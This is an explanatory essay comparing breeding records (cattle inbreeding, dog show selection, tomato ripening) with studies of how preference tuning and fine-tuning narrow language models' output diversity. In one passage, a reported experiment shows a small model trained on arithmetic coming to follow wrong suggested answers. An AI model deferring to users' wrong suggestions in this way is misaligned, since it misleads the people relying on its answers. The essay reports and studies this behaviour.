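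The same cytoplasm made plants highly sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. In 1970 that strain spread from the South through the Corn Belt in a single season. It destroyed about 15% of the national crop, a loss of roughly $1 billion at the time, and some southern farmers lost far more than 15%. The industry was able to return to normal cytoplasm and removing tassels within a couple of years because breeders still had seed without the Texas type.

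In 1969, a survey of the hybrids' nuclear genes could have found plenty of variety. Texas cytoplasm spread because it saved labor, and it did no visible harm until the fungus arrived. The preference signal therefore gave breeders no reason to keep an alternative in the fields.

### Different kinds of diversity and the limits of the records

| Record | Kind of diversity measured |
|---|---|
| Inbreeding in Holstein, French and Angus cattle | Variety across the whole genome, within one breed |
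| Holstein sire lines | Variety of Y chromosomes |
| The APAF1 defect | Variants of a single gene |
| Broiler variance estimates | Heritable variation in two selected traits |
| Studies of released crop varieties | Differences between varieties |
| The 1970 blight | One shared feature across the planted area |

The records of Holstein inbreeding and broiler variance are more consistent than they appear, because they cover very different numbers of generations. The broiler line's inbreeding implies an effective population size of about 80, and Dutch-Flemish pedigrees give 79 for Holstein bulls in 1986–2015. But the chickens went through 39 generations in 23 years, while the bulls went through about six in 30 years. Over those generations, drift would remove about 22% of the chickens' variance and 4% of the bulls'. Even at 2.1% per generation, the bulls would need about 12 generations to lose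 as much as the chickens. Rising inbreeding can therefore harm Holsteins through lost pregnancies and lower yields long before breeders run short of variance in milk production.

The within-breed figures do not include the loss of whole breeds. In the Netherlands, the Holstein largely replaced the Dutch Friesian over the last century (Hulsegge, Oldenbroek and colleagues, 2022, *Selection and Drift*). Pig-breeding companies similarly set some of their lines aside as they merged. Oldenbroek and Windig report that the old Landrace pig lines in the Dutch gene bank hold about 10% of the combined diversity that the current commercial line lacks.

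Commercial records are least reliable for identifying causes. When the Dutch-Flemish program widened its index around 2000, it also began to limit relatedness among the parents it chose, so the pause in inbreeding could have come from either change. Inbreeding slowed in Canada and Denmark at about the same time without the Dutch-Flemish program's formal method for limiting relatedness, which suggests that the method was not the only cause.

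Selection and drift are also hard to separate. Doekes and colleagues tried to separate them by simulating how variants would pass through the real pedigree by chance alone. About 9% of the real markers changed more than did 95% of the simulated ones, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Selection had therefore changed some parts of the genome, but most individual changes were no larger than drift could produce. The pedigree itself also reflects selection, because breeders chose which bulls became fathers. Some of the change attributed to drift is therefore an indirect effect of selection.

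## Records from breeding to human taste

Dog shows and preference tuning both select for what people like. A dairy index converts measured yields into dollars, whereas a dog show judge decides which dog comes closest to a written ideal. Breeders have selected pedigree dogs this way for about 150 years.

### Stud books, standards and popular sires

Most modern dog breeds are less than 200 years old and descend from a few founders. Each has a *stud book*, or register of pedigrees. Once a kennel club closes the book, only puppies of registered parents can join the breed, so no gene variants enter from outside. *Whole-genome sequence, SNP chips and pedigree structure* reports that in the pedigrees it covers, inbreeding starts to rise when breeders establish a breed, often immediately, and rises further when a registry recognizes it.

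A *breed standard* describes the ideal dog of a breed. According to *A new future for dog breeding* (2025), the breed's country of origin writes the standard under the rules of the FCI, an international federation of kennel clubs, while in the United States each breed's own club writes it. Judges rank dogs against the standard, and breeders then seek out the winning males as sires. These males father a large share of the next generation, which geneticists call the *popular-sire effect*.

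*Retrospective Analysis for Genetic Improvement of Hip Joints of Cohort Labrador Retrievers* draws on American records in which one male fathered 807 puppies and no female had more than 34. *Genomic diversity and population structure of the Leonberger dog breed* reports that a quarter of Leonberger sires produced two-thirds of all offspring. Three of the breed's 22 founders account for almost 46% of the ancestry of dogs born in 2016.

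Popular sires cause inbreeding even if every breeder avoids mating relatives. *Trends in genetic diversity for all Kennel Club registered pedigree dog breeds* (Lewis, Abhayaratne and Blott, 2015) gives the extreme case of a small breed in which one unrelated male mates with every female. His puppies are not inbred, but they are all half siblings, so the next generation is inbred.

As in Holstein cattle, a large population does little to protect a dog breed's genetic diversity. *Study explores inbreeding, which puts dogs at risk of birth defects* (Gallagher, 2008) reports an analysis of British pedigrees in which 20,000 Boxers had an effective population size of about 70, and 12,000 Rough Collies had one of about 50. Lewis and colleagues later studied all 215 breeds that the UK Kennel Club recognized. Of these, 116 had enough registrations to calculate an effective size for 1980–2014, and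 29 of the 116 were below 50. Effective size was not significantly related to the number of dogs registered. English Springer Spaniels, with almost 10,900 registrations a year, had an effective size of 45, while Sealyham Terriers, with 87 a year, had one of 111.

Inbreeding rose fastest in the 1980s and 1990s. After 2000 it fell slightly on average, which Lewis and colleagues think may reflect looser British quarantine rules and more imported breeding dogs. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because imported dogs often have incomplete pedigrees and may share unrecorded ancestors with British dogs.

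### Inbreeding levels and veterinary care

DNA tests can estimate inbreeding even when pedigree records are missing ancestors. Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*, used commercial DNA tests of 49,378 dogs to estimate inbreeding in 227 breeds. The average was 24.9%, about the level in puppies whose parents are full siblings, and only 12 breeds were below 10%.

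For 162 of these breeds, the researchers also had a pet insurer's records from 2011–2016, mostly from Sweden. They counted veterinary care other than routine prevention per 10,000 dog-years of insurance.

| Breed's average inbreeding | Number of breeds | Care events per 10,000 dog-years | Compared with mixed-breed dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-breed dogs | – | 1,265 | – |
| Under 12.5% | 11 | 1,282 | +1% |
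| 12.5–25% | 66 | 1,537 | +22% |
| Over 25% | 85 | 1,626 | +29% |

These differences overstate the effect of inbreeding alone, because breeds also differ in size and shape. Bannasch and colleagues therefore left out 14 flat-faced breeds and fitted a model with both inbreeding and body weight. For a 30 kg dog, the model predicts 10% more care events at 40% inbreeding than at zero. It predicts a larger difference for size, with 37% more events for a 60 kg dog than for a 5 kg dog at 25% inbreeding.

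Border Terriers, Basenjis and Collies don't fit the pattern. They are highly inbred but need little veterinary care, perhaps because earlier inbreeding exposed harmful variants and selection removed them. The study compares breed averages, so it can't show that a more inbred dog is less healthy than others of its own breed. Some of the researchers worked for Wisdom Health, which sells the DNA test.

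The least inbred breeds included the Danish-Swedish Farmdog and the Mudi, a Hungarian herding dog. Bannasch and colleagues point out that such breeds have a consistent type without high inbreeding. So breeders can make dogs look alike without making them similar across the whole genome.

### How judging produces extremes

Breed standards often use words like "short" or "large" without giving a number. *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians* notes that they tend to describe an ideal instead of an acceptable range, which leaves room for exaggeration. An early Bulldog standard, quoted in *Disorders of Bulldogs under primary veterinary care in the UK in 2013*, called for a head "the larger the better". In the terms of the earlier calculations on reward shapes, this is a reward that keeps rising with the score, while a standard that specified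 a range would be a reward with a peak.

Even a standard that merely requires a short muzzle can work this way, because judges compare the dogs in front of them. If most of the dogs already have short muzzles, a dog needs an even shorter one to stand out. Its offspring then lower the average muzzle length at the next show.

The Bulldog changed quickly under this kind of selection. According to *English Bulldogs in the UK*, the breed standard and show fashion gave it a shorter face, a heavier build and bowed forelegs during the 1890s, and critics at the time called the new type "degenerate". Drake and Klingenberg's *The pace of morphological change* (2008) found that the skulls of St Bernards became steadily broader over nearly 120 years, and that the palate and upper jaw tilted relative to the rest of the skull. Both changes matched the breed standard. But showing doesn't always have this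 effect. *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs* also found changes in the St Bernard, but no significant change in bull terriers or Newfoundlands, where the researchers had expected it.

### Muzzle length and breathing

Selection for a flat face shortens a dog's skull more than the soft tissue inside it, and this tissue can block the airway, a condition called brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome. Affected dogs may struggle to exercise, sleep or cool down. In *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015) measured how the risk depends on muzzle length divided by the length of the top of the head. This ratio may be 0.08 for a pug and 0.35 for a boxer.

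They first studied 700 dogs of all shapes at a referral hospital. More than 80% of dogs with a ratio below 0.1 had the syndrome, and none with a ratio of 0.5 or more did. Hospital patients may be unusually sick, so they then examined 154 short-muzzled dogs from outside the hospital, mostly from breeders. The two groups gave nearly identical estimates. For a dog of unspecified breed with a 20 cm neck, the predicted risk was 68–69% at a ratio of 0.1 and 31–32% at 0.2.

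Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found a much weaker relationship in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*. They tested the breathing of 898 dogs from 14 short-headed breeds before and after exercise. The muzzle ratio explained only about 16% of the variation in whether a dog had any abnormal breathing noise, and adding narrow nostrils and excess weight raised this to only 20%. King Charles Spaniels had an average ratio of just 0.05, yet 40% of them breathed normally, compared with 11% of Pekingese.

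Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Packer and colleagues included long-muzzled dogs in their first study, which makes the effect of muzzle length easy to see. They also looked for dogs with the clinical syndrome, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues counted even noises audible only with a stethoscope. Within an extreme breed, muzzles are so similar that their length can't explain much. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* found little variation in the ratio within pugs, French Bulldogs and Bulldogs, and a weak link with the syndrome in only one of the three breeds.

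This lack of variation also makes the problem harder to reverse. The longest-muzzled Japanese Chin that Packer and colleagues measured had a ratio of only 0.13 and a predicted risk of 83%. Breeders who wanted a much longer muzzle might have to cross the breed with another. In flat-faced breeds where some dogs still breathe well, Tomlinson and colleagues recommend choosing parents by a breathing test, which is more accurate than judging by shape.

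### Whose taste counts

In *Selective attraction to shorter muzzles in dogs is a hidden driver*, Bognár, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) compare the shortening of dogs' muzzles to runaway selection, in which a preference and the preferred trait become more extreme together. They suggest that people like flat faces because they resemble babies' faces. In nature, this process stops once the trait reduces survival or reproduction too much. Veterinarians remove much of this limit by operating on the airways of flat-faced dogs and delivering their puppies by Caesarean section.

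Yet most people may not want the extreme version. Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty versus the beast*, showed 4,899 people in the UK computer-generated pictures of three flat-faced breeds. French Bulldogs with a longer muzzle and fewer wrinkles scored an average of 5.3 out of 10 for attractiveness, compared with 3.2 for the current typical look and 2.1 for a more extreme one. Results were similar for Pugs and Bulldogs. Even owners of purebred flat-faced dogs preferred the milder versions.

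The survey probably exaggerates how widespread this preference is. 91% of respondents were women, and a fifth worked with animals. Veterinary practices and animal charities helped recruit them, and everyone saw the mildest picture first. Youens and colleagues also cite earlier research in which owners of extreme breeds found flat faces more desirable than other dog owners did. People who dislike flat faces can buy another breed, which leaves the choice of flat-faced puppies to those who like them. The public's average taste therefore has little influence on the breed.

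### Tomatoes and correlated responses

Plant breeders selected tomatoes whose unripe fruit is evenly light green, without the dark green shoulders of many older varieties. Such fruit ripens to an even red, which looks good and makes it easier to harvest at the right time. In *Uniform ripening Encodes a Golden 2-like Transcription Factor Regulating Tomato Fruit Chloroplast Development*, Powell and colleagues (2012) traced the color to a gene called SlGLK2, which controls how many chloroplasts develop in the fruit. Chloroplasts are the green parts of cells that carry out photosynthesis.

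The gene doesn't work in the uniform varieties. When the researchers suppressed it in other tomatoes, they got the same pale unripe fruit. When they made this gene or a closely related one more active, the fruit had more chloroplasts and contained more sugar when ripe. Most of a tomato's sugar comes from the leaves, but the fruit makes some of its own, so breeders who chose the even color also reduced the sugar. Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes* links the inactive gene to the weaker sweetness of uniformly red tomatoes.

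Nobody had selected for less sugar. Geneticists call such a change a *correlated response*, in which selection on one trait changes another that is genetically tied to it. The strength of the tie is the *genetic correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the breeding values for two traits go together. For one generation,

correlated response = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic correlation × additive genetic standard deviation of the second trait.

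The correlation determines how much of the parents' genetic lead in the selected trait carries over to the other one.

Suppose egg number in the earlier flock of meat chickens has an additive genetic standard deviation of 10 eggs and a genetic correlation with body weight of −0.24, which was the starting value in the commercial broiler line. Selecting only on weight would then lower the average egg number by about 1.40 × 0.63 × 0.24 × 10 = 2 eggs per hen in one generation, or by about 4 at the broiler line's later correlation of −0.45. The hens could still vary as much in egg number as before.

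Dairy cows and pigs show similar side effects. Douhard and colleagues report that annual milk yield has risen by 140 kg a year since the 1970s through breeding and better management. They also cite several studies that link higher productivity in livestock to worse health and fertility. Rauw (2016), in *Improving Animal Welfare through Genetic Selection*, describes a comparison of French sows of a 1977 type with sows of a 1998 type, bred for large litters and lean growth. The 1998-type sows paid less attention to their piglets in the first hours after birth, and more of their piglets were at risk of dying.

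Douhard and colleagues compared breeds and lines of different productivity and found little support for the popular explanation that an animal bred to produce more has less energy left to maintain its body. Selection for using less feed per unit of product usually reduced the energy spent on maintenance but didn't harm survival or later reproduction. So breeders can't assume that every gain does hidden harm of this kind, and have to measure the other traits.

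How long a correlation lasts depends on its cause. If one gene affects both traits, as in the tomato, mating can't separate them. If the traits depend on different genes whose variants happen to occur together, mating reshuffles the variants and gradually weakens the link. Language models can also change in ways that nobody rewarded, although their training involves no such reshuffling.

### Variety between breeds

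Human taste has also made dogs more varied. *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs* counts more than 400 breeds and describes their variety of form as unmatched in any other species. Some of this variety predates modern breeding. According to Popular Archaeology's *The diverse and distinctive forms of domestic dogs first appeared*, dogs living soon after the last ice age already had about half the range of skull shapes seen today.

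Dividing a population into closed breeds can increase its total variation even though each breed loses some. In standard theory, for a trait that nobody selects, an inbreeding level of F leaves a fraction 1 − F of the original additive variance within each breed, while differences between breeds add 2F times the original. At F = 0.25, close to the average that Bannasch and colleagues found, 75% remains within breeds and differences between them add 50%, for a total of 125% of the original. This calculation assumes that many breeds drifted apart at random from one large population and that the effects of genes add up. Selection toward different ideals, such as the Chihuahua's and the Great Dane's, adds further differences.

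A breeder who works within only one breed still has just the 75%. Getting the rest requires crossing with other breeds, which many stud books forbid.

Differences in taste preserve variety only if people with different tastes can each choose which animals to breed. Suppose half the judges want dogs 10 cm taller than the current average and half want them 10 cm shorter, and a judge's score falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. If a club averages the scores, a dog of average height wins. Selection then reduces the variation in height and produces dogs that are nobody's ideal. If one group were larger, a majority vote would favor its ideal. If the two groups keep separate breeding lines, they can end up with two types 20 cm apart. A developer who combines many people's ratings into one reward faces the same problem as the club.

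Border Collies have separate lines for shows and for herding. Ács, Bokor and Nagy (2019), in *Population Structure Analysis of the Border Collie Dog Breed in Hungary*, found detectable genetic differences between the two lines and a decline in the breed's overall variability as breeders repeatedly chose dogs with similar show features. *Effects of Long-Term Selection in the Border Collie Dog Breed* suggests that the different aims can maintain variation, and notes that Hungary still has few working dogs compared with show dogs. A minority taste can therefore preserve a distinct type, but that type can still lose diversity through drift unless its supporters breed from enough dogs.

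Separate lines can also make a breed's statistics misleading. Lewis and colleagues suggest this as one reason why English Springer Spaniels have such a small effective population size for their numbers. If the show and working lines each become more inbred, the effective population size calculated for the whole breed falls, even though the lines are growing more different from each other. Breeders could recover some of the lost variation by mating dogs from the two lines, without going outside the breed.

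## Controlled experiments on tuned language models

In 2022 a writer known as Janus published an essay about mode collapse in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that heavily favored 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. The essay linked the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples instead. In 2023 the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, no longer favored 97, and that the tuned models were not consistently less random than the base model. The comparison covered only how evenly each model spread its probability over the next word. One critic replied that a model could vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party. A 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues,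 described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), compared whole answers. Reinforcement learning made summaries less varied, both within one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when the models followed general instructions. The dispute treated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as rival explanations, although fine-tuning on highly rated samples also uses a preference signal, as the pass mark did in the earlier calculations.

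### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Some developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every training stage, so researchers can see at which stage variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines that descend from it.

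The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied direct preference optimization with about 200,000 ranked pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct line answers directly. To build it, they took the fine-tuned Think model, fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and applied the same two later stages. For the six models in the RL-Zero line, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

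Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summarization, coding, math, story writing and questions on contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. Average diversity across the tasks fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score, which estimates how many of the 16 answers are effectively distinct, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for a fully tuned model.

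The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's diversity loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow source of the examples, since both teacher models come from related lines. This resembles founding a breeding population from two related animals.

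The Instruct figure of −38 combines two rounds of fine-tuning. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, where diversity had fallen to 38% of the base level, and training on broader examples then raised it to 62%. New training text can therefore restore variety, much as a cross with outside stock does. The distance measure does not show whether the base model's own answers came back or the new teachers supplied different ones.

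In story writing, a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may come from the base model's tendency to repeat itself, which lowers its score for distinct phrases. An AI judge rated the tuned stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On the contested topics in the PRISM dataset, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity.

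The RL-Zero models kept so much diversity partly because they changed less. On grade-school math problems, their first answers were right 50–61% of the time, close to the base model's 56% and far below the Think model's 93%. The AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Although the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, three of the six lost between 44% and 51% of it on Alpaca, a set of general requests.

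Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. They report that this restored diversity on no task, and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights rather than in the answer format. Their figures for summarization do not fit this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on summaries of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may be largely mistakes. Diversity mostly changed little on the other tasks.

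### Other model families

Studies of other models disagree about which stage reduces diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same family, with a measure based on how hard it is for a language model to predict each new answer from the previous ones. Diversity fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after direct preference optimization, and again after reinforcement learning. This is fairly strong evidence because the three comparisons were specified in advance and the order was the same on two sets of prompts.

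*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a contrary result by Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization reduced it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test drew answers that all had the same meaning.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable stories were at every training stage of two models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage, the study collected 20 stories for each of ten prompts and used a base model from the other family to score how surprising each token (a word or piece of a word) was. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 25% less. Direct preference optimization added nothing to this drop. However, when each family's own final model scored the stories, they did become less surprising at that stage too, so later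 training still changed the writing in a way that the outside model's scores did not show.

Predictability and variety are different properties, since ten stories can each be easy to predict and still have ten different plots. The disagreement about stages therefore comes partly from what the researchers measured. The rest probably comes from differences in the models' training data.

### Errors and correct answers

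A model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, and that loss is desirable. To separate it from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls by 0.20 among all the answers and by 0.15 among the correct ones, they attribute three-quarters of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of errors.

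The table reports this for the base model and the final Instruct model on two tasks. In IFEval, the model receives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, so very different texts can all be correct. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which the benchmark then runs.

| Task | Answers counted | Base model | Instruct model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | All | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.195 |
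| IFEval | Correct only | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| HumanEval | All | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.318 |
| HumanEval | Correct only | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.032 |

On IFEval, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83.4% of the loss to genuine narrowing, and the averages in the table imply 91% for this model. On HumanEval the share was about a tenth, because most of the base model's variety came from programs that did not work. On math tasks it was 57–64%.

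The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing. The calculation requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model solved few problems, so its score comes from a small and probably easier set. Sentence embeddings are also a crude way to compare programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs on a scale from 0 to 1, the Think model's HumanEval solutions differed by 0.53 on average. Programs from the base model and the RL-Zero models differed by 0.89, but that was on a different coding test, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

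Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample several answers and choose among them, just as breeders gain less from selection when their animals vary less. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On grade-school math, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, and its 16 answers were nearly identical, so the extra ones added little information. On HumanEval, the Think model did better than the Instruct model with one attempt per problem (88% against 81%) but worse with 16 attempts (96% against 98%).

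### Models more varied than people

For some uses, the right standard is how much people's answers vary rather than how much the base model's do. For example, a company that uses a model to simulate survey respondents wants as much disagreement as a real survey would find.

Skobelev and colleagues divide the average similarity of two model answers by the average similarity of two human answers. When answers either match or don't, the average similarity is the chance that two random answers are the same. This chance equals the sum of the squared shares used earlier for the effective number of kinds. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means that it has more, which the researchers call *over-dispersion*.

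Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models with people. They call these base models, but all four had already been instruction-tuned. On programming problems, the ratio of human to model effective choices ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. At the lowest ratio, the model had about 35% more effective choices than people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were less varied than people, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

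Extra variety is not necessarily good, because a model can be more varied than people simply by missing their preference. Suppose 80% of people choose one answer and 20% choose another, while a model chooses each half the time. Two people agree 68% of the time and two model answers agree 50% of the time, so the ratio of model agreement to human agreement is about 0.74. In the programming test, errors may also have added to the models' variety, since the human reference contained only accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

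These results are consistent with the losses in Olmo 3, because a tuned model can be much less varied than its base model and still be more varied than people.

When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on human answers, the ratios moved toward 1 from both above and below. To explain this, they prove that the gap between the two average similarities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If fine-tuning reduces the divergence to 0.01, for instance, the gap can be at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not inherently reduce a model's diversity, and the content of the Think line's training examples better explains its steep loss.

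### Raters' taste for familiar text

People's ratings can also favor typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as

reward = usefulness + α × log(reference probability),

where α is the weight that raters give to text the reference model already finds likely. Substituting this into the optimum of KL-penalized training gives

tuned probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness ÷ β).

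Without the bias, two equally useful answers keep their reference ratio, so the 9 to 1 ratio in the earlier example would not change. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 81 to 1.

To test whether raters have such a bias, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the answer more likely under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated weight on likelihood was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Under the usual formula for reward models, a weight of 0.57 means that an answer whose tokens are on average twice as likely would win about 60% of comparisons with an equally correct one.

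Some of this preference may be reasonable. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable.

Zhang and colleagues call the bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but the weight of 0.57 alone does not show how much of the lost diversity the bias explains. That weight cannot go directly into the formula, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Researchers could measure the bias's share by tuning two copies of a model on the same prompts, removing the bias from one set of ratings, and comparing the diversity of the results. The bias also cannot directly explain losses from fine-tuning on examples that nobody had rated.

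Raters who like familiar text pull answers toward what is already common, unlike the dog show judges who favored extremes. The raters' preference acts like the peaked reward in the earlier calculations, so it reduces variety without moving the average much.

Language models are increasingly used as raters. If tuning made a model prefer predictable writing, its ratings would further narrow the next model trained on them. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by asking every training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr to choose the better story in 200 pairs written by the other model family. With story length held constant, no tuned judge's preference for the more predictable story exceeded the base model's by as much as one percentage point. The data do not rule out a somewhat larger effect, up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

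Training also left the judges more easily swayed by story length and by the order in which the stories appeared. When asked which story was "more creative" instead of "better", they could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

### The Price equation and unrewarded traits

Tuning can also change properties of the answers that the reward does not score. In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes how selection changes the average of any trait, including traits not under selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a training step.

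Suppose an answer has probability P before the step and P′ after it, and let s be its score for some trait, such as 1 if it contains a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't. Let w = P′ ÷ P be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. The average trait score then changes by

Σ P′s − Σ Ps = Σ Pws − Σ Ps.

The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of w under the old probabilities is also 1. Multiplying the last term by this average changes nothing, and gives

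change in average trait = average(w × s) − average(w) × average(s) = Cov(w, s).

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers contain a list, and a training step multiplies the probability of each such answer by 1.05. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.05 − 0.4 = 0.02, so the share of answers with lists rises to 42%. This can happen even if lists don't affect the reward, as long as lists are more common among high-scoring answers. This effect is the counterpart of the correlated response that made uniformly colored tomatoes less sweet.

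If an answer's trait score can change during the step, the equation has a second term, average(w × change in s). This term is zero for a property of the text, because a list is still a list whichever model produces it. The term usually matters in animals, because offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage, and heritability enters the breeder's equation through it.

The equation also applies to diversity if the trait is the square of a score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training keeps only the best 20%, so w is 5 above the cut-off and 0 below it. The average score rises from 0 to 1.40, and the average squared score rises from 1 to 2.18. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it falls from 1 to 2.18 − 1.40², or about 0.22. This matches the 22% found earlier for the chickens chosen as parents.

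Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. They constructed a trait that correlated with an action's quality but did not affect its reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation implies.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure how much the model deferred to suggestions, they asked each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and checked whether the answer changed to match.

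When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect stayed near zero. This makes sense for a model that is weak at arithmetic, because following suggestions helps it only if they are right more often than a guess among four options, which is right 25% of the time. The final changes calculated from the Price equation were within 0.033 of the measured ones.

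Training rewarded deference to suggestions, because deference directly produces more correct answers when most suggestions are right. It is therefore not a pure case of an unrewarded trait, and it became a fault only when the suggestions were wrong.

In a further test, Soubki and colleagues chose 15 features that a separate tool had extracted from a model's internal activity. At the start, some were positively correlated with correct answers, some negatively, and some hardly at all. They trained only the layers after the point where they measured the features, so that the second term of the equation was zero. During 20 steps of training on math problems, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, mostly within the first five steps. The calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where perfect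 agreement would give 1 for both.

This close agreement shows that the researchers could estimate the covariance well from samples, but not that they could have predicted the changes, because calculating w requires the model's probabilities after the step. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes. Breeders can use the breeder's equation to forecast the next generation because they estimate heritability beforehand, but these tests include no comparable advance estimate.

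### How much to attribute to preference signals

In the Think line of Olmo 3, 62% of the base model's diversity disappeared before training used any ranked pairs, so preference tuning of Olmo itself cannot have caused this loss. Preference tuning of other models may have contributed, because Olmo's training examples came from other models, and developers had already tuned at least some of these on preferences. A model that learns to imitate another model's narrow range of outputs can inherit the effects of that model's tuning.

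The loss at the next stage is also hard to interpret. Direct preference optimization cut diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line and 4 in the Think line, but the Think line started the stage with less. Relative to those starting levels, the losses were about 37% and 11%. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, many of them synthetic, so the figures do not isolate the effect of human taste. The reinforcement learning stage mainly rewarded checkable results. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, which shows that reinforcement learning need not destroy it, but they were not trained on people's preferences.

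Released checkpoints don't include a control like the unselected lines in the wheel-running mouse experiment. A suitable control would be a copy of the model trained on the same pairs with the preferences shuffled at random. Any diversity it lost would come from the training procedure or the texts, and any further loss of diversity in the normally trained model would come from the preferences.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) come closer to such a control. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained two copies of a model on the same questions, one toward each side. The training differed only in which side was favored, so any difference between the two copies must come from the training signal.

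The models increasingly gave the favored answer, whichever side it was. After supervised fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two topics the researchers had left out of training. They also became worse at giving the other answer when explicitly told to. Dierking and colleagues found both effects with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on a reward model. With the last two methods, a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model made the models even worse at giving the other answer when told to. A one-sided signal can therefore narrow a model through any of these methods, so comparing the stages of an ordinary training run does not separate the effect of preference signals from other causes.

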